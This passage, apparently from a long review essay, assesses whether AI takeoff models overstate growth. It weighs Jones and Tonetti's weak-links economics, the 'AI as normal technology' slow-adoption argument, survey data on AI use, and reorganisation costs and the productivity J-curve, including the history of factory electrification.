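So machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did, and this accounts for essentially all of the growth. Handing a task to a machine adds nothing at first, because firms switch when the machine and the worker cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving and the worker would not have.

They then ask what would have happened if firms had never automated another task after 1950. They estimate that machines did about a third of tasks that year and 81% in 2023. In this scenario, machines improve as fast as they actually did, but only at the tasks they already did in 1950. Those tasks become so cheap that capital's share of income falls to nearly zero instead of reaching 42%. Further improvement then hardly matters, and at least 87% of TFP growth disappears.

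Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks machines did each decade. They had its Deep Research tool list essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated them at each date. In the January 2026 version of the paper, they called this the "weak link" in their results. Their worry was justified, because if the true automation rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machine and human improvement drops from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1, and the paper gives no figure for the lost growth in that case. By comparison, changing the elasticity to 0.1 or 0.5 moves the 87% to 57% or 134% (a figure above 100% means that productivity would have fallen).

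If the 87% figure is about right, it also supports the other side. Most growth would then have come from machines taking over new tasks, so an AI system that quickly took over the remaining fifth could have a very large effect.

### Two simulations of the future

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. Output funds research, research produces ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. They run the model with two rates of machine improvement.

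| | Machines improve as in all private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial lead of machines over people, per year | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Share of remaining tasks automated per year, at first | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth | 2.5% in 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Explosion | None this century | Around 2060 |

In the slow case, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the fast case, the whole economy behaves like the industry with the fastest measured automation, and growth still takes about 40 years to explode. That case begins with growth of 4.2%, about twice the historical rate. If the break from historical trends comes later than the simulation assumes, the explosion also comes later.

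Jones and Tonetti also vary how many tasks people will always have to do. If automation follows past patterns, this makes no visible difference for 75 years, because automation is still far from complete by then even in the version where machines eventually do everything. In the fast case it makes a large difference. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth never explodes, and it eventually falls to the rate at which people improve.

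They mark all of these numbers as preliminary, and the numbers have changed between versions. The extra income in 2060 if past patterns continue was 19% in January and 13% in March, and the corresponding figure in Jones's slides from May is 15%. Growth in the slow case has stayed slow throughout. Growth in 2040 in the fast case rose from just under 10% in March to 13% in the newer version, according to the blog Bayesian Investor, which also reports that the elasticity is now 0.2.

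### Is the dispute about the elasticity or the speed?

Takeoff models already contain weak links. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.67 in Davidson's model and about 0.61 in GATE. Both values are below one, so every task is essential in those models too. A critic can argue that these models make the weak links too easy to replace, but not that they omit them.

The gap between 0.3 and 0.67 looks small, but it has large effects. This table applies Jones and Tonetti's formula to each elasticity and shows the multiple by which GDP rises if machines supply unlimited amounts of certain tasks:

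| Elasticity | Software (2% of GDP) | Cognitive work (a third) | 95% of GDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 (Jones and Tonetti, newer version) | 1.005 | 1.11 | 2.1 |
| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti, March) | 1.009 | 1.19 | 3.6 |
| 0.61 (GATE) | 1.03 | 1.87 | 100 |
| 0.67 (Davidson) | 1.04 | 2.25 | 400 |

For software, everyone agrees that the gain is small. For 95% of the economy, they disagree by a factor of more than a hundred.

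The evidence favours the lower values, though not decisively. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3. They also cite newer estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than any of these, because firms in the studies could also respond to prices by automating more tasks. They also point to computers, whose share of US business income fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% while computing power grew enormously. We would expect this if computing is hard to substitute for other things. On this evidence, both Davidson's value and GATE's look high.

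A higher elasticity could even turn Jones and Tonetti's slow case into an explosive one. They show that growth explodes when a measure of feedback strength exceeds one, and that this measure is approximately

(human improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / initial growth rate.

The measure is about 1.0 at the historical automation rate of 1.7% and about 2.1 at the computer industry's 4%, assuming human improvement of 0.5%, initial growth of 3% (including population growth) and an elasticity of 0.3. With Davidson's elasticity and the historical automation rate, it is 1.9. Switching to Davidson's elasticity therefore raises the measure about as much as assuming that the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry.

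But the computer case takes 40 years to explode even with an elasticity of about 2, so the elasticity can't be the main reason that takeoff models produce an explosion within a few years. The models differ far more in the speed of automation. At 1.7% a year, machines need about 41 years to take over half of the remaining tasks, and at 4% they need about 17, although the rate rises during the simulations. In Davidson's median run, AI goes from being able to readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in about three years.

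Bayesian Investor similarly attributes the slow growth Jones projects almost entirely to the elasticity, but argues that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. The blogger expects robots to match people at general physical work around 2030, and growth of at least 30% by 2040. Jones and Tonetti, by contrast, suggest that people may keep some work for decades, such as running a kindergarten classroom or rewiring a renovated building. Whether robots can rewire buildings in 2030 depends on progress in robotics, which can't be estimated from the elasticity.

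*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey of experts, found that they disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how quickly AI will progress. That counts against the idea that economists haven't noticed how good AI is getting. But the survey doesn't show whether the elasticity or the speed of automation matters more, since highly capable AI could take over tasks slowly if robots are scarce or customers want to deal with people.

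### What the economists' model leaves out

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, responds to the January version of the paper and notes that there is little about AI in it. A growth economist would have recognised all of its parts ten years earlier. Coey suggests several changes, most of which would make growth faster:

- Innovation raises productivity across all tasks, when businesses would have strong reasons to aim it at the bottlenecks.
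- Ideas about AI are no different from other ideas, so AI can't specifically improve itself.
- The parameters of the research equation never change, although AI might help researchers combine earlier work and choose better experiments.
- There are no digital workers whose numbers can grow quickly.
- A machine either takes over a task or leaves it alone, so it never helps a person do a bottleneck task better.

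The objection about where businesses aim their research seems the strongest. When weak links limit output, whatever remains scarce becomes expensive, so the reward for automating it keeps rising. But a large reward doesn't guarantee quick success. Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a US defence agency's robot-car race in 2005.

Adding digital workers to Jones and Tonetti's model would probably change its results less than one might expect, because the model's machines can already multiply through investment and can fully replace a person at any task they do well enough. A digital worker would be another kind of machine in this model. It would speed up growth if it were cheaper than existing machines or could do tasks they can't. The second condition again depends on what AI will be able to do. Coey admits that suggesting extensions is much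 easier than building them.

Davidson and colleagues add one of the missing pieces by modeling how research in each sector makes research in other sectors more productive. Automating software research can therefore do far more than make software cheap. This is how their simulation can reach a singularity within six years, while in Jones and Tonetti's static example unlimited software adds about 2% to GDP. They also find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result "if task automation advances sufficiently fast".

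That condition matters because Jones and Tonetti doubt that machines will take over the last weak links quickly. They accept that growth can explode once this happens, and it does in their own fast case. The finding by Davidson and colleagues therefore refutes the claim that weak links make an explosion impossible, but it gives an economist who expects slow automation no reason to expect a singularity within six years.

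*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) supports the same limited point with a different mechanism. Machines and labour are poor substitutes for each other at any given level of automation, but using more machines generates data, which makes more tasks automatable. Output can grow without limit in finite time if both machines and data accumulate, but growth is finite if only one does.

Another reply is that the historical pattern may not hold. In the past, people always complemented machines, so labour eventually became the bottleneck as machines accumulated. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that this would stop if AI and dexterous robots could replace almost all skilled labour. It still expects growth to build up relatively gradually at first, because people will have to help build the first capable robots.

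### Bias, or different assumptions about automation?

Mostly the two sides make forecasts that depend on different conditions. Jones and Tonetti's slow case projects growth if machines keep improving as they have since 1950. Davidson's model projects what happens if rising effective compute lets AI do every cognitive task. Both projections could be right. To show that Davidson's is biased as a prediction, economists need evidence that AI will take over the remaining tasks more slowly than he assumes. Data on how slowly earlier machines took over tasks are some evidence, but they end in 2023 and contain very little about the technology in dispute.

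Jones and Tonetti's slow case would itself be a biased prediction if AI breaks with the past even moderately. They treat their two cases as extremes and expect reality to be a mix. But even the fast case is too slow for someone who thinks AI will automate work faster than computers ever did.

The elasticity is a better reason to call the models biased, because both sides need a value for it and economists have measured something close to it. If the true value is closer to 0.3 than to 0.67, takeoff models overstate how much partial automation raises output, possibly by a lot. In Davidson's model, a lower elasticity would also reduce how much AI helps with research before it can do all the research itself, which would lengthen capability takeoff. It is hard to say by how much, because the estimates come from whole economies and are weak evidence of how easily an AI company can substitute one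 research task for another.

Stronger weak links don't necessarily make impact takeoff last longer. Suppose that machines take over the economy's tasks at a steady pace over ten years, supply each automated task in unlimited amounts, and leave everything else unchanged. With Davidson's elasticity, output has doubled after about three years, seven years before full automation. With an elasticity of 0.3, output doesn't double until the eighth year, only two years before full automation. In the second case, the economists would be right that growth stays modest for most of the decade, but the time from the first doubling of output to full automation would be much shorter.

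Jones warns that weak links delay AI's benefits while its harms "can come quickly". An attacker can do damage by breaking a single link in a process that needs all of them. Slow GDP growth would therefore be poor evidence that dangerous capabilities are arriving slowly.

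## The slow-adoption case for bias: AI as normal technology

Economists who stress weak links expect some tasks to stay beyond AI for a long time. Other critics expect slow change even if AI learns to do nearly everything, because people and organisations take decades to make full use of a new technology. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

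Their argument starts from the claim that AI affects the world when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it. Between the two are four stages, each with its own speed limits. Slides by Narayanan, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, set them out roughly like this:

| Stage | How to measure progress | What limits its speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Methods, such as language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
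| Products, such as an AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps people | A capable model may still be unreliable |
| Early adoption | Surveys | Users have to learn the tool and avoid its risks |
| Adaptation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Delays at the later stages also slow the earlier ones. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve in a similar way, since a better car can drive in more conditions and collect better data. But that process took more than two decades because developers could safely expand the driving only a little in each round.

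The last premise is that better AI can't remove most of these limits, because they lie outside AI, in areas such as the law and the organisation of factories, which a system doesn't change by redesigning itself. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think their argument holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", and they expect the largest economic effects to take decades.

### How well the premises hold

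The claim that impact comes from deployment is almost true by definition if deployment includes every use of AI. The claim is more informative if deployment means adoption by ordinary organisations, but then it has exceptions. An AI company can use an unreleased model in its own research without any customer changing anything, and attackers can use AI without waiting for ordinary organisations to adopt it. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge the point about attackers in their newsletter, and their views on misuse rest on a separate argument about whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. The essay also excludes military AI. Slow adoption is therefore mainly an argument about jobs, output and other effects that require many organisations to change.

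The evidence for limits on the speed of adoption is strongest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most rely on decades-old statistical techniques. They also describe a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

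Scott Alexander, one of the writers of *AI 2027*, replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that these examples cover only the most cautious adopters, while the most aggressive ones will set the pace. A hospital has to buy a sepsis tool and train its staff, but a doctor can just open a chatbot. He cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) cites an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors in 2024 had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys presumably asked different doctors or counted different things, so I would not rely much on either.

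Which adopters matter depends on the outcome. If the economy has weak links, its output depends heavily on the slowest sectors. But a single company that automates its own research can build much better AI even if no hospital adopts AI.

Alexander also draws a different lesson from self-driving cars. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so he thinks AI took decades because it learns inefficiently from data. In his view, modellers should treat this efficiency as a parameter that can improve, not as a speed limit. This is a good answer to the claim that AI will always need enormous amounts of practice, but a weaker one when the delay comes from waiting for results. If it takes a year to find out whether a drug works, an AI that learns more from each patient still has to wait that year.

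The weakest premise seems to be that better AI can't remove outside limits. Alexander expects superintelligent AI to remove some of them, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits are "(and should be)" external to AI systems. But even if people should keep these limits, they may not. Governments that fear falling behind could relax safety rules, for instance.

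Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want to loosen some bottlenecks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation to study what slows AI's effects and how institutions could change. One of their examples is whether drugs could be tested faster. If reforms like this succeed, AI will spread faster than it would under today's institutions.

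### Is self-improvement the real disagreement?

Alexander's main disagreement is about what happens inside AI companies. He expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years and become so capable that today's limits stop mattering. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that he is wrong about where they disagree. They doubt that self-improvement is close, but their forecast doesn't depend on that doubt, because a better technical design wouldn't remove limits outside AI. They declined to answer him point by point because they expected to talk past him in turn.

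Their own caveats suggest that self-improvement matters more than this. In a footnote to the guide, they concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" a discontinuity such as self-improvement makes AI's future impacts very different from past ones. He also argued that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. The slow-adoption forecast is conditional too, because it makes an exception for discontinuities such as self-improvement.

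Another critic, theahura (2026), reduces the debate in *AI is not a normal technology* to whether AI will be able to do everything people can do, including managing other AIs. This leaves out the part of the slow-adoption argument that doesn't concern ability. For example, even an AI that gives better legal advice than any lawyer can't replace lawyers where the law forbids it to give advice.

### Which model outputs slow adoption affects

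The argument applies most directly to impact takeoff. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, GATE's growth figures and the growth in world output in Davidson's simulations are much too high as predictions. Davidson already expected his simulations to overstate growth, but he roughly estimates that actual deployment would take ten years, much less than the several decades that earlier general-purpose technologies took.

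A uniform adoption delay postpones impact takeoff without lengthening it, so the normal-technology view predicts a gradual impact only if adoption is uneven. Suppose AI learns to do all of today's work over three years. If some industries take two years to adopt it and others take 20, the effects could be spread over as many as 21 years. Narayanan and Kapoor do expect different sectors to change at different times.

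They also argue that as AI makes some work cheap, people will shift to other tasks, including ones that don't exist today, so the set of tasks to automate will keep changing. Davidson avoids this problem by counting tasks as they were in 2020. His model can therefore reach 100% automation while people still have plenty of work, which is another reason not to read his capability milestone as a forecast of employment.

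Capability takeoff slows only if AI developers need something from the outside world. Narayanan argues in his slides that AI has finished learning from the internet and must now learn by doing. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the learning in each industry, or even in each company, and privacy rules may prevent them from pooling the data. Some knowledge also requires experiments on people. Slow adoption could also reduce the revenue that pays for chips.

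These limits could matter a lot for reaching AI that can readily automate every cognitive task, because some tasks depend on knowledge that only hospitals or law firms have. They matter much less for a software intelligence explosion, since an AI company can run most of the experiments on its own computers. Alexander, like Davidson, expects little delay in adoption at AI companies, and notes that they already use their latest models.

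Recent evidence from OpenAI supports him on this point. Its agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), and some AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. The company has evidently not waited for the rest of the economy to adopt AI. But OpenAI also says people are still central to the work, and the agents fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models).

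Kapoor and colleagues think the gap between AI's performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones is growing. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Weakness at open-ended tasks could slow capability takeoff considerably, but it is a limit on what AI can do, not a delay in adopting it. A modeller who included it as both a weak link and an adoption delay would count it twice.

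### Many users, shallow use

Surveys give very different answers about how many people and firms use AI:

| Survey | What it measures | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Census Bureau, December 2025 | Firms using AI | 18% |
| US Census Bureau, November 2025 to January 2026 | The same, weighted by employment | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | US labour force using generative AI | 41% |
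| Atlanta Fed business survey, November 2025 | Firms using AI, weighted by employment | 78% |

All the adoption rates except the 32% come from a comparison by the Federal Reserve (2026). TechInformed attributes much of the gap between 18% and 78% to firm size, because firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of US firms but 56.2% of employment. But when Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) weighted the Census answers by employment in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, the rate rose only to 32%, so the surveys must also differ in whom they reach or what they count as use.

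The number of users is rising. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows the Census Bureau's rate of AI use among all firms rising from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% around the start of October 2026. At that pace, it would take almost eight more years to reach 90%, although adoption often speeds up before it levels off. Willison (2026) calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that the rate among firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30% in February to 41% in October. Comparisons over longer periods are unreliable because the Bureau broadened its question in November 2025 and, under an executive order, has asked firms about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI since October 19, 2026.

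Use is much shallower than one might expect from these numbers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms use AI, but that executives themselves use it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. TechInformed reports from Census data that 57% of the US firms that use AI in some business function use it in no more than three. The same article describes a study of people's work messages to AI, which found that industries differed more in which tasks people tried than in how much they used AI for those tasks.

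Few firms report that AI has changed how many people they employ. In the Census survey from November 2025 to February 2026, 2.3% said AI had increased their employment over the previous six months, 2.0% said it had reduced it, and the rest reported no change. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, notes that the answers were almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives and found that nine in ten saw no effect from AI on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expect larger effects over the next three years, but on average they predict a productivity gain of only 1.4%.

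Deeper use of AI may have larger effects. Bonney and colleagues found that employment tended to fall at firms that built AI into their business functions or invested in it operationally. After accounting for this, they found no such association for workers' use of AI on individual tasks. This is a correlation, so firms that were already shrinking may have been more eager to automate.

So far, then, adoption has been broad but shallow, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But this is only weak evidence that they are right, because someone who expects a fast takeoff would also expect small effects while AI can do only parts of most jobs. The surveys of employment and productivity also predate the best current models. Firms may have changed little because change is hard, or because AI wasn't yet good enough to justify it.

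### What would count against each side

Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of their thesis, because the thesis is about AI's effects, not its abilities. The better test is the lag between when AI can reliably do a kind of work and when organisations depend on it for that work.

Their view would be hard to defend if that lag shrank to months as AI improved, especially in medicine, law and other regulated fields. Surveys would then show more hours of use and larger changes in employment soon after new abilities appeared. Their view would also be weaker if new companies built around AI, which have no old workflows to reorganise, quickly took customers from established ones. A further rise in the share of firms that use AI for something would not be enough to undermine it.

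A prediction of fast impact takeoff would look wrong if AI had been able to do most work cheaply and reliably for ten years and firms still employed people to do it. Slow adoption across the economy wouldn't refute a prediction of fast capability takeoff, though. To refute that, we would need to see outside constraints slow AI development itself. For instance, AI might get better at medicine only as quickly as hospitals allowed its use, or AI companies might automate most of their research and then have to wait for outside data before making further progress.

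## Reorganisation costs and the productivity J-curve

Firms that adopt a new technology often have to change much of how they operate before it pays off. A manufacturer that buys an AI system to schedule production also needs reliable data on its machines, managers who know when to overrule the system, and jobs designed around it. Economists call these intangible capital. Like machinery, they cost money to build and raise output for years afterwards, but they have no physical form and mostly don't appear on a balance sheet.

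General-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, spread through most of the economy, keep improving and lead to many further inventions. They also need a lot of intangible capital. A computer can serve thousands of purposes, so each firm has to work out how to use it, and often has to redesign its production to get the full benefit. If AI is similar, its effect on output should arrive well after the technology itself, and a takeoff model that leaves out the redesign will predict growth earlier than it happens.

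### Why measured productivity dips and then jumps

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) offer an explanation in *The Productivity J-Curve*. While a firm builds intangible capital, statisticians count the workers and machines it uses but not the asset they are building, so they understate the firm's productivity. Later, they count the extra goods the asset helps produce but still don't count the asset, so they overstate the firm's productivity. The error forms a J when plotted over time because it falls below zero before rising above it.

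Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each of whom makes one unit of goods a year. Useful AI becomes available at the start of year 2. To use it, the firm takes 20 workers off production for two years, a total of 40 worker-years, to redesign its processes and train the others. From year 4, all 100 workers make goods again and produce 130 units a year. If we treat the new processes as something the firm rents each year for a quarter of the labour that went into them, the processes count as 10 extra workers.

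| Year | Workers on redesign | Goods made | Measured productivity | Actual productivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 20 | 80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0 | 130 | 1.30 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 0 | 130 | 1.30 | 1.18 |

Measured productivity is goods divided by workers. Actual productivity also counts the redesign, as 20 units of output a year while the firm builds it and 10 units of input a year once the firm uses it. Measured productivity falls by 20% during the building period, although the firm is no less productive than before, and then rises to 30% above its original level, which overstates the actual gain of 18%.

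For the whole economy, each type of investment causes an error in productivity growth of

actual growth − measured growth = (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y) × (g_I − g_K).

z is the price of a unit of measured investment, such as software, and λ is its value to the firm once installed, including the intangible capital that goes with it. If every dollar of software requires nine dollars of training and redesign, λ/z is 10. The term zI/Y is measured investment as a share of output, and the last term is how much faster that investment grows than the capital stock. If software spending is 2% of output and grows five percentage points faster than the capital stock, statisticians understate productivity growth by 9 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.9 percentage points a year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues set λ/z to 10 and estimated that software led to an understatement of 0.86 points at the end of 2016.

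The last term produces the J-curve. Investment in a new technology at first grows much faster than the capital stock. When investment growth slows, the term turns negative and statisticians overstate growth. Once both grow at the same rate, the error disappears. Corporate research and development is already close to that point. Each dollar spent on it adds roughly two to three dollars to a firm's market value, but spending has grown so steadily that the uncounted part barely affects measured growth. A technology can therefore need a lot of intangible capital without causing a J-curve.

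In the 2021 version of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that counting the intangible capital linked to computer hardware and software raises US productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9%. That is a large correction, but it doesn't explain why productivity growth slowed after 2004. In the 2018 version, which also covered research and development, the correction made the slowdown larger, because it added 0.9 percentage points a year to growth from 1995 to 2004 but only 0.45 from 2005 to 2017.

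### Delayed output and uncounted output

People use the J-curve to support two claims that are easy to confuse: that reorganisation delays the benefits of a technology, and that statisticians miss output that already exists. In the example, the gain from AI arrives two years after AI does. Better statistics would show the 20 units of redesign work that the firm does in each of those years, but would not make the gain arrive sooner.

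This uncounted output does little for customers, who get fewer goods in years 2 and 3 whether or not statisticians count it. The firm's total production doesn't catch up with what it would have made without AI until year 5.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues' method can't fully separate delay from mismeasurement. They infer intangible capital from the gap between a firm's stock-market value and its recorded assets. In their model, that gap also reflects the output a firm loses when it installs new equipment, and this loss grows as the firm invests faster.

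Because of both effects, a takeoff model without reorganisation costs will overstate GDP growth at first and may understate it later. The example firm's measured productivity jumps by 63% between years 3 and 4, much more than AI's actual contribution. If many firms finished reorganising at about the same time, impact takeoff measured by GDP would start later than in the model but could be shorter.

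### Forty years of electric motors

The economic historian Paul David made the best-known case for long delays in his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Factories first used electric motors in about 1884 (based on dates in Devine, 1983), but steam engines still provided around 80% of their mechanical power at the turn of the century. David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999) puts electricity's share at just over half in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. TFP in US manufacturing also responded slowly, growing by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929.

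At first, many factories added electric motors to their existing equipment. Under group drive, one motor turned a long shaft that powered several machines, so the machines had to stand near the shaft. Unit drive gave each machine its own motor, so factories no longer needed heavy shafts or walls strong enough to support them. Managers could put everything on one floor, arrange the machines in the order that materials passed through them, and alter one department without stopping the others.

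Owners were slow to make this change largely because their old factories still worked, and replacing them wasn't profitable. Electricity from utilities also stayed relatively expensive until 1914–17. Changes in the labour market also contributed to the surge in the 1920s. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, industrial wages had risen by 50 to 70% relative to prices, and employers had begun to hire more carefully and keep workers longer. The 35 years between the first factory motor and the surge include a long wait for cheap power and for old buildings to wear out, so they are a poor estimate of how long reorganisation takes once a firm wants to do it.

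In *Powering Up Productivity* (2020), Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues found much shorter delays. They compared industries that used a lot of power with those that used little, in US counties near early hydroelectric plants and in those farther away. Near the plants, productivity in the power-intensive industries was already growing faster by 1900. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, those industries were using more capital per worker and a different mix of workers. When Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries without regard to location, they found the familiar long delay. They suggest that electricity spread slowly because at first it wasn't worth much to most factories.

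This weakens electrification as evidence that reorganisation must take decades. But the study uses totals for each industry and county, so it can't show how many factories had already switched to unit drive. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) notes that the original census returns for individual factories no longer exist. In this debate, "fast" means within ten years, which is still more than three times as long as Davidson's median takeoff.

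### AI in American factories

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for a J-curve in individual businesses. Working with the US Census Bureau, they surveyed about 28,500 manufacturing plants on their use of AI in 2021. They also compared about 55,000 manufacturing firms in 2012 and 2017, and followed the surviving firms' growth until 2021.

Plants whose AI use was one standard deviation higher had 1.33% lower total factor productivity, after accounting for management practices, other software and equipment. Well-run plants are usually more likely to adopt new technology, which should make a loss harder to find. Comparing each firm with its own past gave a loss of about 2%.

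The paper also contains a much larger estimate, a 44% loss, which is easy to misuse. To isolate the effect of AI, McElheran and colleagues relied on whether plant managers named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle. The estimate applies only to plants that adopted AI because they happened to have the expertise, about 3% of the sample. The researchers also had to assume that this expertise affects productivity only by increasing AI use, which several checks supported but could not prove.

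The recovery was small. Among firms that survived, one standard deviation more AI use in 2017 was associated with 0.8% more employment growth over the next four years, while employment in the sector fell by 1.5%. Labour productivity grew by only about 0.3% more, much less than the earlier 2% loss, though the two figures measure productivity differently. Among young firms, labour productivity grew by about 2% more. McElheran and colleagues warn that these gains may be overstated, because they are harder to attribute to AI than the initial losses.

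Most of the losses came from plants more than 25 years old. These plants gave up management routines that had worked, such as having ordinary employees review performance figures, which accounts for roughly half of their loss. So they seem to have destroyed useful intangible capital as well as building new capital. Stocks of half-finished goods also rose, a sign that AI had disrupted production. McElheran and colleagues therefore attribute the losses to "costly adjustment (not just mismeasurement)".

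These data cover older AI, such as machine vision and sales forecasting software. Generative AI can be much easier to start using, but a firm that wants AI agents to run whole processes may have to reorganise as much as these factories did.

### Is the US economy in the dip?

National figures are consistent with a J-curve, but also with AI having had little effect on productivity so far. US output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8% in the last quarter of 2025. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, prefers a measure that removes the effect of running people and machines harder. That measure grew by only 0.2% over the year. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, think that AI's effect on productivity has been small so far and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI.

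Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, sees a J-curve in progress. In Feng Difan's report for Yicai (2026), he says some firms have hired people to explore AI but aren't yet producing more, most haven't used it on a large scale, and perhaps 10% have made large gains. He estimates that AI has added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, disagrees in the same report. By his calculations, total factor productivity (TFP) didn't drive the growth in labour productivity in 2024 and 2025, and TFP has since fallen.

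Anyone who blames weak productivity figures on the J-curve needs separate evidence that firms are building intangible capital quickly. Carollo and colleagues document a sharp rise in spending on data centres, but that doesn't show that firms are retraining their workers, and most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Firms that haven't started to reorganise aren't in the dip yet, so it may still lie ahead for much of the economy.

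### How much of this applies to takeoff models

Reorganisation costs are a strong reason to think takeoff models overstate early economic growth. In GATE, for example, a digital worker adds to output as soon as the planner runs it. But including one such cost doesn't necessarily make growth slow. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models displaced workers' search for new jobs. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and growth reaches 15% a year even with nearly one in five cognitive workers unemployed.

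Rapid progress in AI could also make reorganisation harder. A firm that spends two years redesigning its work around one generation of AI may find that the next generation needs a different design, so some firms may sensibly wait until progress slows. If capability takeoff lasts three years, it could be over before most firms have finished reorganising even once.

These costs are probably much lower inside AI companies. Models of a software intelligence explosion measure progress by how good the software is, so uncounted output doesn't affect them and only real delays matter. AI companies build their own tools, employ people who understand them, and can rearrange most of their work without moving machinery. They still have to decide what agents may do unsupervised, find ways to check the results, and change how researchers share work and computing power. Davidson's 30% allowance for frictions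 already includes lags in using AI for AI research. The factory studies don't show whether that allowance is large enough, because AI companies have little in common with 30-year-old plants.

AI might also do much of the reorganising, since documenting processes, cleaning data, rewriting old software and preparing training are all cognitive work. If AI did three quarters of the redesign in the example, the firm would take five workers off production instead of 20, and measured productivity would dip by 5% instead of 20%. Better AI would also make reorganisation more worthwhile. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the obstacles plants named most often were cost and the lack of a suitable use. Cheaper, more capable AI would reduce both.

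But making the work cheaper doesn't remove every delay. Staff have to accept new roles, managers have to learn when to trust the system, and a firm may need a full year of orders to find out whether a new schedule works. The routines that old factories abandoned relied on knowledge held by workers on the factory floor, which an AI system working from written records could easily miss. AI good enough to handle all this would also arrive late in takeoff. It would do little for the first firms to reorganise and much more for the last, so the economic effects could start slowly and then speed up.

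New firms could avoid many of these costs by designing their work around AI from the start. The results for young manufacturers support this idea, but new firms can be slow to replace old ones. During electrification, owners kept old factories running for decades. Large existing firms also have advantages. McElheran and colleagues found that plants without AI became more productive when other plants in the same company used it. A new company might take over a market for software or advertising within a few years, but a new hospital needs buildings, licences and staff before it can treat patients.

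## Whether omitted factors multiply, overlap or cancel

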